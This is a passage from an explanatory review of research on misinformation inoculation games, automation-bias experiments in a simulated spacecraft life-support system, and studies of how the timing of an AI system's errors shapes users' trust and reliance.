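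All four teams found the original effect. Among the 180 people who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by d = 0.58, but belief in true tweets also fell, by d = 0.51. The AUC did not change, and in a Bayesian test the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. One of the four teams found a larger drop for false tweets than for true ones, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.04).

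*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* leaves open whether players believed the tweets less or only used the rating scale more strictly. The difference matters for AI users because scoring every answer lower does no harm if they go on using the same ones, but if they come to doubt every answer, they will waste time on checks.

The strongest result in the game's favour came from Iyengar and others (2023), who tested 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities and found that discrimination improved by d = 0.45. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so scores may have risen because the second set was easier.

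*Re-Examining the Bad News Game* tested whether an easier second set of headlines explained the Indian result. In this preregistered study, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and randomly assigned which set came first. Neither discrimination (d = 0.04) nor bias (d = 0.10) changed significantly. People who saw the headlines in the original order did not get better at telling them apart either, so an easier second set can't be the whole explanation.

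The new study also has weaknesses. Each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, the headlines were older by then, and there was no control group. The study had far fewer participants than the Indian study, though enough to detect an effect of 0.30.

Two of its three authors had written the 2023 reanalysis, so it is less independent than the Canadian replications. But it provides some evidence that the game doesn't always breed distrust, because overall these players didn't become significantly stricter.

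### The reply

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to the critics by applying the same kind of analysis, signal detection theory, to 33 experiments on games and videos with 37,025 participants. Both consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

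This reply separates discrimination from bias, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had asked researchers to do, and draws on far more experiments. The psychologist Tom Stafford, who reviews the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that the team preregistered the analysis and published its data and code. In the team's ROC plot, the curve for people who had received a lesson bows further towards the upper left over its whole length, so the gain doesn't depend on how strict people were. Stafford moved back towards thinking that inoculation works.

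Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as using misinformation with unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, but the Canadian students, who wrote or chose their own tweets, found no gain, which is some reason to take the reservation seriously.

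### Why the two analyses disagree

Part of the disagreement is about precision. The 2023 reanalysis estimated the games' effect on discrimination at 0.08, but the reported statistics imply an uncertainty range of about −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both no gain and a gain as large as many of those in the video experiments. This estimate is therefore too imprecise to support the title's claim that the games "do not improve" discrimination, though the Canadian replications make a large gain less likely.

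The margin is wide partly because the reanalysis calculated a separate AUC for each person, often from only two or three true items, so a single odd rating can change a person's AUC a great deal. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the results for individuals and whole experiments together and pulls unreliable estimates towards the average. With 37,025 people, such a model can detect a gain that a smaller analysis could not distinguish from noise.

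The two analyses also covered different kinds of training. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies in March 2022 and included only games. Simchon and colleagues included videos, which may well work better. The games reward players for producing misinformation and teach them little about what reliable news looks like, while the videos explain one technique at a time.

The test items may matter even more. In the video experiments described earlier, people had to tell invented manipulative posts from neutral versions of the same posts. In most of the game experiments, they had to tell false news from true news. A video about emotional language could make people much better at the first task without helping them with the second, because emotional language also appears in true news and is missing from some false news. Polarisation is one of the game's six warning signs, but Seabrooke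 and colleagues mention research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers too.

None of this fully explains the disagreement about bias. The 2023 reanalysis and the Canadian replications both found that players became clearly stricter, but Simchon and colleagues found no such shift. If their model measures bias much as B″D does, better discrimination with unchanged bias would mean that people accepted more of the reliable items as well as fewer of the unreliable ones. Few individual game experiments found that. The videos, with their matched neutral posts, may have offset a shift in the games, but settling this would require separate results for comparable items.

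A third analysis supports the critics, though with weaker evidence. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, combined 30 experiments on many kinds of intervention, with 30,530 participants in total. Inoculation did not improve discrimination and made people more inclined to judge information false. But only 729 people in the main analysis, and 2,711 in the extended one, had received inoculation alone, according to the preprint's supplement. The researchers also converted ratings into true-or-false answers and dropped ratings at the midpoint of the scale, which discards some information that an ROC curve uses.

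In that preprint, paying people for correct answers did improve discrimination without making them stricter. Some participants in these experiments may therefore have had the necessary skill but not bothered to use it.

The evidence suggests that the games help people tell true items from false ones only slightly at best, and often make them more suspicious of true items. The case for the videos is better, although it rests largely on experiments by their developers.

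### Adding feedback or a reminder about accuracy

Leder and others (2024) added feedback exercises to *Bad News* and tested the result in an experiment with 2,558 people. Seabrooke and colleagues report that those who played the game and did the exercises became slightly better at discrimination (d = 0.06), while those who only played did not (d = −0.05, not significant). The shift towards rejecting items was 0.16 with the exercises and 0.35 without them, so the exercises may have limited suspicion more than they sharpened judgment.

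Two further experiments by the same team had no control group. In one, with 882 people, discrimination improved by 0.19 and people became slightly more willing to accept items. In the other, with 419 people, there was no significant change. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible, but think feedback is promising because it lets people learn from many examples instead of a list of rules. They cite their own study, in which this kind of training markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

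Inoculation could also be paired with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether something is true. Researchers from Cornell University and MIT tested this combination in five studies with 7,286 people. The headlines they used were based on true and false content about current events, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that inoculation against emotional language improved people's ability to tell true from false only when an accuracy prompt accompanied it. A likely reason is that the lesson teaches people to ask whether a headline is manipulative, and the prompt reminds them to ask whether it is true.

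Guo and colleagues tried a related idea with 749 American adults. Their full briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation and let people practise on three claims with feedback. It also included a warning that a claim can use a persuasion strategy and still be true. Everyone then rated 20 claims, including seven true ones and 13 falsehoods written by GPT-4o.

Belief in true claims was almost the same with and without the briefing (5.08 to 5.09 out of 7 in every group), so this lesson did not spread distrust. But the main outcome, the gap between ratings of true and false claims, grew by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant before correction for multiple tests. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of measure, as Higham and colleagues' example would suggest.

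The briefing helped with claims on topics that people called unfamiliar, where the gap grew by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. The uncertainty range for the first figure is wide, from 0.03 to 0.80. An accuracy prompt alone made no significant difference.

The briefing did not reduce people's belief in true claims, with or without the warning that persuasion is not proof of falsehood, so the warning did not seem necessary to protect that belief. The warning did make a clear difference for one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the part of various survey respondents. When it received only the list of strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the warning added, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower.

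A gain on unfamiliar topics would help people who ask chatbots about things they don't know. But a chatbot that gets a supplier's revenue wrong uses none of the persuasion strategies in the briefing, so the briefing would give the office worker little to look for.

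## Automation failures during training in a spacecraft simulator

Most of the inoculation trials asked people what they thought of a headline or a post, and none recorded whether people checked anything before accepting it. Psychologists in Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology counted checks directly while students ran a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that was right most of the time. Some students saw the aid fail early on, while others were only told that it could. The comparison bears on Komissarov's claim that instruction can't replace the experience of falling for an AI's error.

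### The simulated spacecraft

AutoCAMS simulates a life-support system that keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. From time to time a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve, a jammed valve or a failed sensor. The aid then raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and, in most versions, proposes what to do. The operator decides whether to send the repair order that fits that diagnosis. If the order is right, the fault is gone a minute later. If it is wrong, the alarm stays on, and the operator has to steady the system by hand and look for the real cause.

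Before sending the order, the operator can compare the diagnosis with the system's own readings, such as tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs every click. Because each fault has its own symptoms, the researchers could work out in advance which readings, usually two to four, would confirm or rule out a diagnosis. An operator's checking score is the share of those readings that the operator opened before sending the order.

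Suppose the aid names a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow at its normal level. The operator opens the flow reading, sees that the flow is far too low, and knows the diagnosis is wrong. A check like this takes seconds, but the operator also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

Operators can rely too much on such an aid in two ways. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. Chatbot users can make both. A lawyer who checks a contract with a chatbot makes an omission error by overlooking a bad clause that the chatbot didn't mention, and a commission error by deleting a sound clause that the chatbot called invalid.

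Rejecting the aid's advice would also have been a mistake. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 students first work without the aid. The students identified between 81% and 87% of faults correctly at the first attempt. With the aid, this rose to about 100%, compared with 91% for a group that kept working alone. These students had practised finding faults by hand for hours, so unlike most chatbot users, they could have judged most diagnoses for themselves.

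### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

In the group's first experiment of this kind, 24 people worked with the aid. Some saw it give false diagnoses during training, and the rest were only told that it might fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent, so they had apparently not become warier of its alarms.

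Bahner and her co-authors then tested training with missed alarms instead of false diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed data from 23. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students and correctly detected and diagnosed all ten for the others. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a false diagnosis for the 14th.

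| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission error at the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

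The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 of 10 people who were only warned and 2 of 11 who had experienced missed alarms. Even with so few people, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). A warning alone did little to prepare people for the first failure, even though it came shortly before they started and included exact instructions.

It is less clear that the experience itself made the difference. The students who were only warned had just watched the aid get ten faults out of ten right, which gave them reason to doubt the warning. The other students had seen it miss two out of ten, so they knew roughly how often it failed, as well as having experienced the failures. Perhaps telling people that the aid misses about one fault in five would have worked just as well. Komissarov's claim depends on whether it would have, and the study could have tested this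 with a third group that was told the number but didn't experience the failures.

The training also gave students ground-truth feedback along with the failures. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and after every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, to make sure they knew about both missed alarms. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, so someone who overlooks an error may count the answer as another success.

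By the second missed alarm, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. One failure on the job had apparently taught the warned students about as much as two failures in training had taught the others. The benefit of the training was that people didn't have to learn from a real emergency, which would matter a great deal on a spacecraft. If an office worker finds out about a first bad figure and can fix it in an hour, the training would have saved only that hour.

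### Suspicion of one function

The missed alarms made students watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, but had no visible effect on how they treated its diagnoses. About three-quarters of each group followed the false diagnosis at the end. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that people distrust the function that failed and keep trusting the rest.

The Berlin students became more careful only where the aid had given them a reason to, whereas many players of *Bad News* came away doubting true news as well as false news. Bahner and colleagues regard this selective caution as a precondition for an appropriate level of trust, but it also left the students unprepared for a different kind of failure. The researchers conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid has.

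With 23 people, a finding of no difference is weak evidence. If missed alarms in training had cut commission errors from three-quarters to a half, an experiment of this size would probably not have detected it. In contrast, an earlier study by Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust does spread from one function of a system to another.

A later experiment supports the Berlin result and is the only one here with a long gap between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults relied very heavily on its diagnoses when these were wrong, so experience of one kind of failure still offered poor protection against another.

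Training can cover both functions of an aid that gives alarms and diagnoses, but a chatbot has no fixed list of functions to cover. Someone who has been misled by an invented citation may start to check citations and still accept the chatbot's arithmetic, summaries and praise. McGuire's results are only partly reassuring, because refuting some arguments protected people against new ones in two of his studies but not, on its own, in the toothbrushing experiment. A course on AI errors would have to choose which failures to demonstrate, and the choice would go out of date as models change. The simulator experiments can't show whether distrust spreads more easily with chatbots, but it may, because everything a chatbot produces comes in the same fluent prose, whereas the aid's alarms and diagnoses were clearly separate.

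### How long one early failure lasts

In the largest of the Berlin experiments, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) tested the effect of a single early failure over a longer session. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. The aid's first diagnosis was false for two of the groups and correct for the other two. Every session ended with a false diagnosis, which came after 5 correct ones in the half-hour sessions and after 20 in the two-hour sessions. The researchers told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. They also told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the end was near.

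In the long sessions, students who had experienced an early automation failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The first group therefore skipped about two-thirds fewer of the necessary readings. This difference showed no sign of shrinking over the two hours, and the extra checks did not measurably slow the students down.

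At the final false diagnosis, 20.4% of the students who had not experienced an early failure made a commission error, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The difference is barely statistically significant. One more error in the early-failure group would have raised the p-value above the usual threshold.

These percentages combine the short and the long sessions. The separate figures give a different impression of how long the protection lasted:

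| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Errors without an early failure | Errors with an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure was associated with seven fewer errors, six of them in the short sessions. In the long sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. With only 22 people per group, the data for the long sessions are compatible with no protection, but also with a reduction of around 20 percentage points. The difference between the short and long sessions could also be due to chance, so it does not prove that protection faded. More thorough checking lasted for two hours, but it remains unproven that the early failure still reduced errors by then.

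Reichenbach and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that checking stayed nearly perfect and so made commission errors less likely. This is plausible, but the comparison that would test it is between only three errors and two.

Students rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who saw an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It then recovered slowly but never reached the level of the group that saw no failure, whose trust kept rising. The researchers estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for one failure, by which they seem to mean that trust returned to its starting level. The figure is rough, because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses.

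Students' trust in the aid rose again, but they did not check it less. From a questionnaire alone, the lesson would have seemed to be wearing off, but the click log showed that students were still acting on it. This is a practical reason to distinguish overreliance from trust, as Ibrahim and colleagues do. In the 45-person experiment, differences in trust between the training groups also disappeared during the test session.

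The early failure led people to open more readings for correct diagnoses, which made up the great majority, but nothing suggests that they became better at guessing which diagnoses needed a check. They came close to checking everything, which is sensible in the simulator because checks are quick. With this kind of aid, students in the 2012 paper took about 21 seconds on average from the alarm to the correct repair order, including any checks. Even with the office worker's three-minute checks, checking everything made sense when the model was wrong 10% of the time, though not when it was wrong 1% of the time. In the long sessions with an early failure, the aid was wrong in 2 of 22 diagnoses, or about 9%, so thorough checking was worthwhile for the students.

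Little evidence suggests that the students also rejected good advice. The 2010 paper doesn't report how often they overruled a correct diagnosis, so d′ can't be calculated. But in the 2012 paper's other experiment, groups with the aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly when the aid was right, so they can hardly have overruled it often. When a check gives a clear answer, a suspicious person who carries it out will still accept a correct diagnosis, and the suspicion only adds the time the check takes.

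### Learned carelessness

Reichenbach and colleagues had expected two feedback loops to determine how much operators check an aid's advice. In the first, correct advice makes the operator trust the aid more and check it less. As long as the aid is right, skipping a check saves effort and has no bad consequences, so the operator skips more checks. Other researchers had called a similar process learned carelessness. In the second loop, a failure lowers trust and makes the operator check more. Reichenbach's team expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

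The trust ratings fit this account well. Trust rose a little with each block of correct diagnoses and dropped steeply after a single false one. The behavioural evidence is much weaker. Students who saw no early failure went on opening about 92% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline over two hours. Three fewer of them made commission errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, whereas learned carelessness should have led to more. That difference is well within chance, but its direction does not support the theory.

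In the other experiment in the 2012 paper, students used a reliable aid for three 40-minute blocks. Over that time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened an average of 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as people learning to check efficiently, and that seems right, since skipping a redundant check does no harm. The skipped checks were more worrying where checking took more work. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, but 91.1% for the hardest, which they could only verify by intervening in the system and watching what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them skipped the most steps on those faults.

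Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects build up over months and years. Runs of success are also longer outside the laboratory. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time gives, on average, 99 right answers for every wrong one, about five times as many as these students saw between failures. If correct answers gradually weaken the habit of checking, an early lesson about a very reliable model has to last through far more of them than the lesson in the simulator did.

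### Looking but not seeing

Counting clicks had a weakness, because some students opened every reading they needed and still followed the false diagnosis. In the clearest example, the 2012 paper, 42 of the 56 students worked with some version of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Eighteen of the 42 followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the readings that contradicted it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without the aid got it right.

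Students who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings failed to match the aid's diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, which suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them.

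The 88-person experiment, which the 2012 paper reports again as its second study, was designed to test this idea. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

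Three of the four people who had looked at the readings without seeming to register them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It was much too low, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. The researchers think these people never took in the value, but they may have taken it in and misremembered it after settling on the diagnosis. Questions asked after the decision can't distinguish between these explanations. Timing data from the other experiment make inattention more likely, though four people are a small basis for a theory.

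The finding means that lessons about AI errors could increase checking without reducing mistakes. A lesson might persuade the office worker to open the annual report every time, but after twenty figures have matched, the worker may glance at the page, see a number of about the right length and move on. An employer who counted how often the worker opened the report would still record every figure as checked. An early failure may also make people read more attentively, but Reichenbach and colleagues do not say which groups the four inattentive students came from.

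### Whether training can prevent the bias

The group's leader co-wrote the best-known statement that training doesn't work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency (insufficient monitoring of an automated system) and automation bias (the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information). They conclude that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

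The review appeared in the same year as the experiment in which an early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. The two can be reconciled because preventing a bias is a higher standard than reducing it. Two of the 44 students who experienced an early failure still followed the second false diagnosis. A reactor engineer might well consider the training a failure, but a company whose staff use chatbots would welcome such a reduction. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues themselves suggested that operators should experience failures during training, and cited the review in support.

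The Berlin experiments agree with the review about instructions. Every student who worked with the aid had heard that it could fail, and most had been explicitly told to check its diagnoses. Yet the share who followed a false diagnosis ranged from about a fifth in two of the experiments to three-quarters in another. Nobody has fully explained why the share varied so much on essentially the same task. This variation is a reason not to use any one of these percentages as a forecast.

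*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes the bias to attention, and finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A lesson that only changes what people believe about an aid may therefore not help them when they are busy. The Berlin students were busy too, as they had to record carbon dioxide levels and click icons, but they still checked more after a failure, which counts in favour of training with failures.

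These findings come from small groups of engineering students who worked for a few hours with automation much older than today's chatbots. The students had trained for the task and were paid to take part, and in the largest experiment they had to pass a skill test first. The aid's failures were also easy to learn from. Each false diagnosis contradicted readings that were one click away, and if a student followed the false diagnosis at the start of a session, the alarm stayed on. No alarm alerts the office worker to a chatbot's wrong revenue figure, so to give a comparable lesson, a trainer would have to choose an error the worker can check, let the worker accept or reject it, and then reveal the correct figure.

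## Early errors and first impressions of an AI system

Students in the spacecraft study who saw a false diagnosis at the start of a session checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards. But they had also seen one more failure than the other students, so the experiment can't show whether the timing mattered. To isolate timing, researchers have to show everyone the same right and wrong answers and change only the order.

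### What a change of order should do

Suppose a user has no idea how often a new assistant errs and considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1,1) prior. It works like a memory of two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong. After the user has seen some real answers, the estimated error rate is

(1 + number of errors) / (2 + number of answers).

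A user who sees 3 errors in 10 answers therefore estimates 4/12, or about 33%. The formula counts the errors and ignores when they came, so the final estimate is the same in any order. The estimates along the way are very different:

| | After 3 answers | After 7 answers | After 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first three answers | 80% | 44% | 33% |
| Errors in the last three answers | 20% | 11% | 33% |

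If people who see errors early trust the system less halfway through the session, or on average over it, they may simply be learning from what they have seen so far. The order of the errors has biased them only if a difference in trust remains at the end.

Users may also have reason to think the system is changing, for example because its maker has updated it. Recent answers then deserve more weight than early ones, but users with a lasting bad first impression give more weight to early errors.

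### Trust after a bad start

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order in which people see an AI system's right and wrong answers affects their trust in it. They analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university entomology courses; the rest were novices. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

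Among the people with training, average trust was much lower when the wrong names came first. That alone proves little, because the simple learner described above would also show a large gap. Its estimate of the classifier's accuracy would average 75% over the eight ratings with the right names first and 21% with the wrong names first, although it would end at 48% in both cases.

People's estimates of the classifier's accuracy at the end of the session are better evidence. Trained people who had started with right names gave significantly higher estimates than those who had started with wrong ones. During the session, trust fell steeply in the group that started with right names, as it should have. It rose only slightly in the group that started with wrong names, whereas the simple learner's estimate would have risen by about 33 percentage points between the first rating and the last.

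In written comments, only 8 of the 27 trained people who saw the system make errors at the start said their trust had grown, and 11 said they had never trusted it. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

Novices trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy whether its errors or its correct answers came first, probably because they couldn't tell a wrong name from a right one and nobody told them which were wrong. Many chatbot users are in the same position when they ask about something they don't know.

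A larger experiment found no lasting effect on trust. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that a fictitious AI model had supposedly drawn around it. The box was in the right place in 60% of the photographs. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one group the model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, in another it fell from 80% to 40%, and in a third it stayed at 60%. Afterwards, all three groups gave the model's accuracy and trustworthiness an average rating between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

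Perhaps the difference comes from how extreme the first impression was. Pesenti and colleagues placed 12 of the 16 errors in the first half for the group that started badly, while the entomologists saw 21 errors in a row. Someone using a chatbot that is usually right would almost never see such a run by chance, but a lesson could easily include one.

Trust can also recover over several days. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches, and in each search only one of 12 houses met all the requirements. People could look through the houses themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion, which they could check by opening the house's details. Within a session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong, and eight groups covered every possible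 sequence of good and bad sessions.

In the group that had one bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Average trust over the three sessions was not significantly lower than in the groups whose bad session came second or last, although the simple learner would have been clearly more distrustful on average. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may come to trust a system that seems to be improving. With about 25 people per group, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

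The study's main evidence for the power of first impressions is weaker. Among groups with only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. But this is also an average over time, and the simple learner would have shown a gap too, with an average estimate of 54% when the good session came first and 26% when it came last.

### What people did with the advice

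A bad first impression might still be useful if it led people to catch more errors. The best evidence that it does is Nourani, Roy and colleagues' *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021). In the study, 110 students used an AI search tool to check whether kitchen staff in 30 videos had followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool detected well, and four involved things it detected badly. Some participants started with the first kind and others with the second. The team had already presented some of the results in a 2020 conference abstract, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

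Participants gave fewer wrong answers about the rules if they saw the tool's weaknesses first. The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation. But these participants also underestimated, by a similar margin, how well the tool detected the things it was good at. They were no better at estimating how badly it detected the rest, so their doubt resembles blanket distrust.

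The 2021 paper attributes these people's fewer wrong answers to their relying more on themselves. That is plausible, and they reported using the tool's explanations less. However, they didn't take significantly longer or run a different number of searches, and the experiment did not record whether they accepted particular wrong results. They may instead have done better because they tackled the difficult rules while still fresh. Explanations of why the tool had selected a video made people more confident in predicting its behaviour but didn't remove the effect of order.

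The face experiment measured agreement as the overlap between the model's box and the person's final box. When the model misplaced its box on a hard photograph, the overlap was 19% among people who had seen most of the errors early and 24% in the other two groups. The order of errors made no such difference on easy photographs. Seeing most of the errors early therefore made people slightly less willing to go along with errors they found hard to judge, even though their trust ratings didn't change. It did not improve their work overall, since people's final boxes covered 75% to 76% of the face in every group.

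The housing experiment gives separate results for right and wrong advice. The next table covers the last search of the third session and includes only people who opened the system's suggestion. The counts are calculated from the group sizes and percentages that Tolmeijer and colleagues report.

| First session | Submitted the suggestion when it was right | Submitted the suggestion when it was wrong |
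|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 29 of 32 (91%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Bad advice | 24 of 33 (73%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |

Four days after a bad first session, people were less likely to submit the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. d′ was about 2.3 after a good start and 2.0 after a bad one, so nothing suggests that the bad start taught people to tell right advice from wrong. Both differences in the table could be due to chance, and the table excludes people who had given up on the system. In the group that got bad advice in all three sessions, the share who opened the suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

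### Giving up on a system that errs

People who give up on a system after seeing it err may lose more than they gain. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey give an example from driving. Drivers who pick a slow route themselves usually think little of it, but they may stop trusting a satnav that picks the same route.

In the first of five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 people, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate 15 of the model's predictions were, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

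The model was better than the human forecasters in every study. Yet people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had just watched it beat a human. Anyone who had expected near-perfect predictions could reasonably lose some confidence in the model, but that doesn't justify preferring a human forecaster with a visibly worse record.

This is a danger for any lesson built around failures, which replaces overreliance with underreliance if it leaves people unwilling to use a tool that would have served them well. But the studies compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, so they can't show whether early errors do more damage than late ones. Participants also had to accept either all of the model's predictions or none of them.

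Later work by the same researchers suggests that this restriction matters. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report three further studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can usually edit an answer, or discard one and keep the next, so they may be less inclined to abandon a chatbot, although they could still waste time redoing good answers.

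### How distrust lingers and spreads

Some errors damage users' trust more than others. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated AI system had answered each of 60 questions correctly, bet up to ten cents on each judgment and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know how to answer them, but the system stated its confidence in each answer. It was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. But for one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, each with a stated confidence of at least 70%.

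People who saw the five errors bet an average of five cents, compared with seven in a control group that saw no such errors. They also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging 78% correctly instead of 89%. After the errors, they won about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Five right answers given with very low confidence did less harm.

People's judgment recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen nine judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. A single confident error did not significantly reduce bets.

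Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, but this was partly justified. By question 10, a typical participant had seen about three answers with a confidence of 70% or more, all of them right. By question 15, three such answers had been right and five wrong. At that point, the simple learner would have given such an answer about a 40% chance of being right. By the last question, its estimate would have risen to about 72%, compared with 94% in the control group.

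The errors did harm by leading people to distrust the system's stated confidence, which was otherwise a useful cue. Outside those five questions, every answer with a confidence of 70% or more was right. Ignoring expressions of confidence is sensible when they are uninformative, but a lesson full of confident chatbot errors could teach people to ignore them even when they are informative.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confident errors affected only maths questions or only trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. But the spacecraft students became no warier of the aid's diagnoses after it had missed alarms. If prebunking spreads distrust, a lesson about invented citations might also make people more careful with a chatbot's arithmetic, which would help only if the arithmetic was unreliable.

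Beliefs about an assistant also carry over between more realistic tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 Americans use a simulated assistant for grammar checking (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). The order of the tasks varied, and each task had ten items. For each item, people decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next item.

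If someone's estimate was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task, it was typically about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues call any carry-over irrational because the tasks are unrelated, but that seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, so its skill at one is at least weak evidence about its skill at another.

They also compared people's learning within each task with the updating described at the start of this section. Because people can hold a starting belief firmly or loosely, the researchers asked participants in advance how much a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate. From the replies, the researchers calculated how many imaginary answers each person's starting belief was worth, and so how far each real answer should move it. Estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should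 have.

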